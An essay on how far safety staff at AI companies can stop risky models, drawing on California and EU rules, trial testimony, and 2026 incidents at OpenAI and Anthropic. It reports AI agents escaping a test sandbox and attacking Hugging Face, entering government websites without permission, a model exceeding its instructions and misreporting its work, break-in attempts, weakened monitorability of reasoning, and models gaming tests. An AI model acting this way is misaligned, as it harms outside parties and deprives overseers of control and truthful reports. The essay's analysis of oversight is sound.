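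The scores measure what companies have published, so a firm could do well with an impressive document that nobody follows, and would do badly with a vague one even if its safety chief were powerful. Advisory committees also earn credit, even though they can have very little formal power, as OpenAI's does.

### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must describe the internal governance that will put the framework into practice, and how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

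The law does not require a safety officer or give anyone a veto. Its main effect on internal power is indirect, because a company that promises in its framework that a particular group will review every model may break the law if it skips the review. A safety team can cite that legal risk, but the risk also gives the company a reason to promise less.

SB 53 gives more direct help to people who report concerns. A developer may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks for telling the authorities or a manager about a substantial danger that they have reasonable cause to believe exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, so a warning could reach the board even if a manager had rejected it.

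Once an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. When Paul Moore lost his job at HBOS, the bank called it a restructuring. Under a rule like California's, a company would need strong evidence for such an explanation. But the protection is narrow, because an ordinary engineer who notices a danger outside their own job may not qualify.

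The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail on how a company should organise itself. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, companies should divide responsibility much as in the three lines model, with a board or similar body overseeing the whole arrangement. The senior manager who monitors the risks should not also run research or product development.

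Under the Code, companies should give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. This addresses the risk of a company defunding its internal veto more directly than SB 53 does, though the company still makes the first judgment about how much is enough. Companies should also not retaliate against workers who take concerns about serious risks to the authorities, and should remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year. A company could follow the Code fully and still let its chief executive overrule the manager responsible for monitoring the risks.

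## What has happened when AI safety staff objected?

Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the board that was supposed to review the model had done so. OpenAI and Microsoft ran this Deployment Safety Board together. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, described the episode in court in May 2026, according to Neuronfeed.

Campbell was a witness in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk claimed that OpenAI had illegally betrayed its nonprofit founding. The trial produced sworn testimony and exhibits of a kind companies normally keep private, which is one reason most of the documented objections come from OpenAI. Far less is public about how Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI treat their safety staff. They may listen to objections, or their disputes may have stayed private.

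### Getting past the safety board

Campbell did not think the model itself posed a huge risk in India, but she told the court that OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Diane Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept damaged O-rings supports this concern. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell also said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

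In another case, the board did get its review. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her the legal department saw no need for a new model to go through the board. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that she said no when asked whether Altman was telling the truth. Tokenfeed adds that she contacted Jason Kwon, then general counsel, and made sure the model went through the board anyway.

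The review survived because someone senior enough to doubt the chief executive checked his statement with the lawyer. A junior engineer might have taken his word for it. Murati spoke under oath, but Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Under Threat of Perjury* that she now runs a rival, Thinking Machines Lab. A false statement about legal advice can also result from a misunderstanding.

### OpenAI closes its safety teams

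In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power later quadrupled, it would be only 5% of the total.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the share of computing power OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI closed the team and said it was spreading the work across its research groups.

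Campbell's team, which worked on readiness for AI that matches human abilities, closed the same year. She testified that OpenAI had become "more like a product-focused organization". In early 2026 OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team, a small group that promoted the company's mission to staff and the public. It made the team's head, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. By August, Achiam and the heads of ethics and safety systems had also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

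None of these teams had the power to stop a release. Closing them could still weaken a veto, because the people who hold it need researchers to tell them what a model can do. But the same work may continue elsewhere in the company, and OpenAI also recruited its current head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026. Figures for safety staff and computing power before and after each closure would show whether OpenAI defunded the work or just moved it.

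### The board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned five days later, after nearly the entire company had threatened to resign, according to AI Productivity's *Murati's Deposition Fills In New Details on Altman's 2023 Firing*. Microsoft, a key investor, had also intervened.

OpenAI's board had the formal authority to remove the chief executive, but it could not make the staff stay. Most of the company's value lay in what its employees knew, and they could take that knowledge to another company. The employees and Microsoft therefore held most of the real authority. The board's brief explanation also gave them little reason to accept the decision.

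Murati testified that Altman was not always honest with her and had undermined her in her job. Yet she backed his return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. People who share an objection may still decide that acting on it would do too much harm.

It is doubtful whether this was a safety veto. The board's public complaint was about candour, not a particular model. A board that cannot trust what the chief executive tells it will struggle to judge whether a model is safe, but that connection is indirect. The trial did not settle the matter. Field concludes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati's documents "mostly confuse her own story".

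### Two disputed dismissals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on keeping future AI from causing serious harm, wrote to OpenAI's board after a hacker stole company secrets. He argued that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. By his account in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the company said it dismissed him for leaking other information, but he believes the decision was politically motivated.

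In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

As with Paul Moore at HBOS, the objection and the dismissal are both on record in these cases, but whether one led to the other is disputed. California's new whistleblower rule would probably not have helped either person. It took effect after Aschenbrenner left, and it covers only catastrophic dangers, so it would not apply to an objection about erotica.

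### Rewriting the promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards.

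Anthropic's argument resembles Bouvard and Lee's model of racing firms, but it is a claim about public safety, and it holds only if having a careful company among the leaders reduces the danger. It is also convenient for a company that wants to keep training. A veto holder at Anthropic can still argue for a pause but can no longer point to a written promise.

OpenAI had added its own clause about less careful rivals in April 2025. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls "watered-down". The group points out that the new framework omits the commitment in the older *Preparedness Framework* to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. The new framework also makes outside testing optional and applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases, leaving out many that it uses internally.

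OpenAI answers that it still follows the older framework, which in places goes beyond what the law requires. But California can fine OpenAI for breaking the new document. If that document doesn't include the older promise to stop, an employee who cites the promise has a weaker legal threat to back it up.

The older framework also did not specify safeguards for Critical models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had intended to write them down before any model reached that level. It had not done so when it announced in August 2026 that its new model Astra might be Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the framework, mostly written in 2023, out of date for models that can hack on their own.

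OpenAI tightened its controls by adding isolation and monitoring, whereas Lehman's executives raised a limit as they approached it. But OpenAI was choosing its standard while it wanted to finish a particular model, which is when people find it hardest to be strict.

### Who knew before the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had emailed senior executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. Their account appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story based partly on the messages.

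The employees had no veto, so the executives could overrule them without breaking any rules. Other people at OpenAI later saw signs of the problem. Most of the dates below come from *Not For Private Gain*, which cites press coverage and OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | A team saw agents exchanging messages on an improvised board | Did not grasp what it meant |
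| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious activity to the hacking tests | Advised that stopping the tests "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | Patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | Found that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | The public learned of OpenAI's role | Began a review overseen by the Safety and Security Committee |

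Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later. Its monitors had not been running on these tests. OpenAI said it had focused them on training runs and internal use of its most advanced models, which it had considered riskier. Later testing led the company to believe that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI already had a way to prevent the attack but had not used it in these tests.

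Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. These signs, especially the message board in May, look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. The decision to resume the tests in July, three days after the agents had crashed a server, is harder to excuse.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, about the earlier escapes. Afterwards, OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing the review, and SecurityBrief reported that the company was briefing it regularly on the new controls. If the committee first heard of the danger after the damage was done, it had no chance to object before the test, though it can still improve the next one.

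OpenAI also brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. But the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing the New York Times, wrote in a letter that OpenAI dictated the terms of their audit and gave them data on only one week of the operation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events.

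### Two delays that nobody announced

Some objections led to delays. On 12 May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and he reported no pushback.

This is the best evidence that an AI company's internal veto has worked. Kolter testified under oath, no known public incident forced the delays, and the company complied. The information requests may be at least as important as the formal ones, because they made the company supply evidence before it could proceed.

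But the two models, the dates and the length of the delays are not public. If each delay lasted three days and fell before a launch date that nobody outside knew, it would have barely affected OpenAI, and the lack of pushback could mean that the committee had not asked for much. A six-month delay to a major product would be far stronger evidence. As a director of the nonprofit that controls the company, Kolter also had an interest in showing that its oversight works.

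The committee may find it hard to know when to ask. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's and the company's boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". On that view, the committee depends on the company for information about the risk.

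### OpenAI pauses work on Astra

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

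A rule written in advance also played a part. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Pfizer dropped torcetrapib about as quickly, but permanently, whereas OpenAI stopped only some of its work for a few weeks.

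OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its 18 August announcement, it listed two developments behind them, with the incident first and Astra's abilities second. The threshold and the breach came within weeks of each other and both were reasons to add safeguards, so nobody can tell whether the threshold alone would have been enough.

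Anthropic offers a rough comparison because its models had also reached outside systems during tests, though through accidental internet access rather than an escape. In mid-August it said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic, which had withdrawn its written commitment to stop, did not stop, unlike the company that still had one. But Anthropic may have had better safeguards, as it claimed, and two companies are too few to show that the commitment made the difference.

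OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pause but gave no figure. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's release slipped by some weeks. On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest training run. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release.

To support that judgment, OpenAI published a test based on the Hugging Face attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. But OpenAI's evaluations also found that Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour. This didn't affect the break-in test, which recorded the model's actions, but in ordinary use a monitor that reads the reasoning has less evidence. OpenAI's researchers had warned that Astra was harder to monitor,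 and the company released it anyway. It is not known whether any of them had wanted to stop the release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra fails its tests

A second pause followed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. The company said it would resume training its most advanced models only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

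On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI held back a finished model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns its researchers had raised. Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then report inaccurately what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, 2026).

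This stop looks the most like a staff veto of any at OpenAI. Researchers found a problem in a particular product, and the company held the product back before anyone outside had used it. The timing was awkward because Altman was due to open OpenAI's annual developer conference the next day.

Still, a model that ignores its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so customers' interests and safety coincided. Executives were also due at the White House the next day, amid pressure on the industry to answer for its models. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which limited the cost. A model that customers loved and only the safety staff considered dangerous would be a harder test.

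OpenAI has not said who made the decisions to stop in August and September. Its framework leaves such decisions to the chief executive or a delegate.

| What stopped | Who is known to have acted | Why it might not show a working veto |
|---|---|---|
| Two model releases, dates unknown | The Safety and Security Committee asked for delays | The delays may have been short |
| Some Astra work, August | Evaluators and experts judged that Astra might be Critical | A serious breach had just happened |
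| The largest training run, until 28 August | Nobody named | Leaders may have chosen caution themselves |
| Training of the most advanced models, September | Nobody named | It followed new incidents |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Researchers raised concerns, and the head of safety systems explained the decision | The fault also made it a worse product |

Staff may also have had influence because they could quit. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. In 2023, employees defeated the board and restored Altman by threatening to resign en masse. In 2026, a similar threat may have helped the people who wanted to slow down. This influence depends on how many colleagues agree and how easily the company could replace them, so a lone objector has very little.

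### Who talks and who stays quiet

Much of this record comes from former employees. On 5 October 2026, several former AI insiders warned the New York City Council about the risk of losing control of AI, and one compared safety fixes to "duct tape that will fall off later". Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk was. People who leave over safety have a reason to speak and often less to lose by speaking, while those who stay may be satisfied or may fear for their jobs. The OpenAI workers who told the New York Times about the ignored emails did so anonymously.

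This can make vetoes look weaker than they are. Suppose safety staff raise 100 objections and win 80. If half the defeats become public but only one in 20 victories does, outsiders will hear about ten defeats and four victories, and conclude that objections fail about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. These numbers are invented, but Kolter's testimony is a real example of the problem. OpenAI's committee had won two formal delays, and the public learned of them because lawyers questioned him in a lawsuit about something else.

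Failed objections can also stay hidden. The executives' replies to the two employees became public only in late September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had stayed inside their test environment, those emails would probably still be private, and the decision to continue would have looked like good judgment to anyone who knew of it.

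## How far do these lessons apply to AI companies?

The committee monitoring the torcetrapib trial could show Pfizer how many patients had died in each group. AI safety staff rarely have figures like that. They usually argue about harm that hasn't happened yet, so an executive who wants to release a model can more easily disagree.

### Tests that people can read two ways

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains why evidence about the dangers of AI models is weak. Companies have to forecast many of these dangers without a record of past accidents. A model may act differently in the laboratory than in the world, or recognise a test and behave well until it ends. The staff who test a model during training are often also building it, and they may unintentionally play down a worrying result.

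Anthropic's tests of how much AI speeds up its own research gave this kind of result. In August 2026 the company told the public that the speed-up was real, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Its own estimate, based on a related index of model capabilities, was 1.9, but *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

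METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, and also said that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A safety officer who wanted to invoke that threshold and a colleague who wanted to carry on would both have had a reasonable case.

Staff can repeat AI tests thousands of times, one advantage they have over shuttle launches. OpenAI could count how often an earlier model tried to break into surrounding systems. An officer with such a count is nearly as well placed as a drug trial's committee, if colleagues accept the test as realistic.

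### A share in the upside

Many AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, including the people who check the models. In Landier and colleagues' theory, a risk manager is a good counterweight only if he gains little when risky projects succeed, but shares let safety staff profit from that success. Suppose a safety researcher owns $2 million of her company's shares, and delaying a major model would lower their price by 3%. The delay would cost her $60,000. If releasing the model carries a 1% chance of a disaster that halves the price, her expected loss from the release is $10,000. The chance of disaster would have to exceed 6% before she would be better off financially with the delay.

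Shares lose value after a disaster, whereas the trader in that theory bears none of the losses. But the share price reflects only the company's losses, which exclude most of the harm to everyone else.

In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing to list its shares on a stock exchange. A listing would make it easier for its staff to sell. The companies don't publish how many shares their safety teams own or have sold, so outsiders can't check whether people with more shares object less.

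Equity can also keep people quiet after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the clause after the press reported it.

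Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard for outsiders, saying that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A company could apply the same principle to its own veto holders by paying them in cash, or in shares they can't sell for many years, though it might then struggle to recruit them.

### No licence, and danger before the launch

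An airline dispatcher who signs for an unsafe flight can lose a certificate, but an AI safety researcher has no licence to lose and few professional rules to cite against a manager. In 2023, Schuett found no established method for auditing the most advanced AI developers, and few people who knew both AI and auditing. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reported that there were still no standards for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it.

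A drug factory can also hold a finished batch in a warehouse while the quality unit decides, but an AI model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a model that tampers with its own successor. Apollo, which tests models for deception, also points out that checking the final version could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began much earlier in development.

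Proposals that allow a veto only at release don't cover the testing that comes before it. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* recommends letting a regulator pause a model only when the developer wants to make it widely available, so that research can continue. Such a regulator would have had no authority over the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Staff who can leave and leaders who want limits

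Rival companies compete to hire AI safety staff, which gives those staff a source of power that the quality staff at GSK's factory lacked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that he asks recruits who chose the company for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This is his own account, and it flatters Anthropic.

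That power may not last. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies will use their best models to automate AI research, their scarcest and most valuable labour. METR guesses that AI already accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. As models take over more of the work, a researcher's threat to resign will probably worry executives less.

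Some leaders also say they want limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow down and that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. Anthropic showed some restraint in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding security flaws. It withheld the model from general release and gave it to a small group of infrastructure companies. As Just Security notes, no regulator could have required that decision or stopped a general release. It is not publicly known whether safety staff had to fight for the decision.

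A sympathetic chief executive makes objecting easier, as the head of Goldman's mortgage business did when he shared the finance chief's worries. But a chief executive can have a change of mind or be replaced. Karpf also points out that Amodei wants to slow a race his company is currently winning, so the limits might benefit the company. A leader may sincerely fear a technology and also prefer rules that protect the company's advantage.

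### An auditor and an overseer inside the company

Schuett wants each leading AI company to set up an internal audit function that reports to the board rather than to senior managers. Auditors would interview people, read documents and attend the meetings where staff discuss test results. They could find out whether the company was following its safety framework in practice or only completing the formalities. A risk officer estimates the risk for the board, and the auditor tells the board how far to trust that estimate. Employees who feared retaliation could also take their concerns to the auditors.

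This would make it harder to bypass a veto holder or deprive one of resources without the board's knowledge, but a superior could still overrule an objection. TD Bank's auditors, similarly, could not make the bank pay for better monitoring.

Schuett also admits that audits cause friction and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence the auditors. OpenAI spent six months testing and refining GPT-4 before release, and he thinks an audit might have found flaws and added weeks or months. He considers the delay worthwhile, partly because a rushed release can hurt the company too. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

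Stix and colleagues focus on the period before release. They propose an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which together would supervise decisions to use a model inside the company and enforce rules about who may use it and for what. The two bodies would rely on technical monitoring as well as human review. Before its own staff could use a model, the company would test it for scheming, meaning that the model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

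The proposal would close the gap that let OpenAI's risky tests run without monitors. Its main weakness is that both bodies would belong to the company, so their independence would depend on who appoints and pays them. If the chief executive could replace a board's members each year, that board would have the same problem as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

### Evaluators from outside

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. METR's team began in August. It held about 15 interviews and had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

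EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove information it judges to be sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

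*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. All three points are serious, but METR did publish its view that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would have been tempted to leave out.

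Funding is unsettled too. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. A draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress would let companies pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator paid this way could still worry about being rehired. Anthropic's policy framework from June had a better answer, which was to have a system rate evaluators and assign them to companies (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

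In November Amodei proposed that federal law require embedded evaluators and risk assessments, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by using government evaluators, who would test models before a company used them internally or released them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies would face civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

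Under the SAFE AI Act, an executive could still overrule the safety staff, but the government could then overrule the executive. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other measures after 18 months.

Anthropic's own draft sets a much higher bar. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. With evidence as ambiguous as METR's, a regulator could rarely show that harm was imminent. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

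### What resident bank examiners achieved

Anthropic and Amodei compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Some evidence suggests that close supervision works. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared similar US banks that received different amounts of attention from the Federal Reserve. The banks with more supervision had safer loans and grew no more slowly. The study measured the effect of supervisors' attention in general, not the effect of placing examiners inside banks.

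Examiners who work inside a bank can still miss the danger. In 2012 about 110 examiners from two agencies worked at JPMorgan Chase, but none was stationed in the investment office that lost about $6 billion on derivatives that year. METR's team at Anthropic had a small fraction as many people.

Examiners can also come to side with the banks they supervise. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. He found that its staff deferred too much to banks and feared contradicting their own superiors. One person told him they had seen the capture begin within three weeks of starting the job. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs who had refused to soften her finding that the firm lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. She sued, claiming she was dismissed for that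 refusal. The New York Fed denied it, and a court dismissed her case on legal grounds without deciding who was right.

Unlike bank examiners, evaluators invited by an AI company have no legal authority, and the company can ask them to leave. Both groups rely on explanations from the people they check, and may hope to work for them one day. Rotating evaluators between companies would weaken those ties, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

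| Proposal | Failure it would do most to prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett's internal audit | Bypassed or defunded | The board hears the warning and does nothing |
| Stix and colleagues' team and board for internal use | Bypassed before release | The company appoints, pays and can replace both |
| Evaluators whom the company invites | Defunded, for lack of data | The company redacts findings or ends the access |
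| SAFE AI Act | Overruled | Government evaluators are too few, or come to side with the company |

### Would the rules do more harm than good?

Delays also harm people, and those people are as hard to identify as the ones a veto saves. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, delaying a useful model by a month could lead to deaths. This is a strong argument against stopping every model for months, but a weaker one against reviewing the few whose test results are inconclusive.

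Rules can also favour large firms. A $20 million review is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $200 million. Limiting the rules to the most advanced models spares most small companies, but not those trying to catch up with the leaders.

The objection about competence is harder to answer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they assess, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. An evaluator who tests a model without the software around it may also misjudge what the two can do together. A government body that cannot match the companies' salaries might block safe models and approve dangerous ones.

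The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework under which a government centre would have to test models before release, but a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would then approve models by default. Making companies wait for approval would protect the public from this, but any staff shortage would delay useful products. The institute counts only about five leading developers, so a well-funded government team could probably keep up with them.

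### One launch, decided twice

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Tuesday. In 1,000 trials, the model tried to get around its restrictions three times, compared with once for its predecessor. Chance alone would make the new model look this much worse almost a third of the time. Ten times as many trials would probably show whether it is worse, but they would take two weeks and cost the company $30 million in sales.

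The head of safety thinks there is a 2% chance of a serious flaw, which the extra trials would reveal. The flaw would cause $5 billion of harm, and the company would pay for a tenth of it. The expected harm is $100 million, so the trials are worth running. But the company's own expected loss is only $10 million, so releasing on Tuesday is more profitable.

At first the company has a committee that can only make recommendations. The committee asks to delay the release by two weeks, and the chief executive asks whether it can show that the model is dangerous. It can't, so he accepts the residual risk and releases the model on time. The recommendation goes into a file that no outsider sees. Most likely nothing goes wrong, and next time the committee asks for less.

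Now suppose nobody can release the model without the head of safety's signature. She refuses to sign, and does not have to prove the flaw exists. The chief executive can overrule her, but only in a signed statement that includes her objection in her own words and goes to the board and a regulator the same day. His lawyers warn that, with the statement in evidence, the company would probably have to pay for half the harm. Its expected loss rises to $50 million, and waiting becomes cheaper.

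If she had put the chance of a flaw at 0.2%, the expected harm would have been $10 million, less than the cost of the delay. The company would have borne half of that, $5 million, so the chief executive would have overruled her, and rightly. The signature and the record make him bear more of the risk he takes, but he still makes the final decision.

He could still get around her by calling the model a minor update that needs no signature, or by letting staff use it for two months before asking her, when a flaw might already have done damage. If a rival were about to launch, waiting might cost $60 million instead of $30 million. He would then overrule her even with the signed statement, although the expected harm would still be $100 million. A rule requiring the rival to run the same trials could bring the cost of waiting back down.
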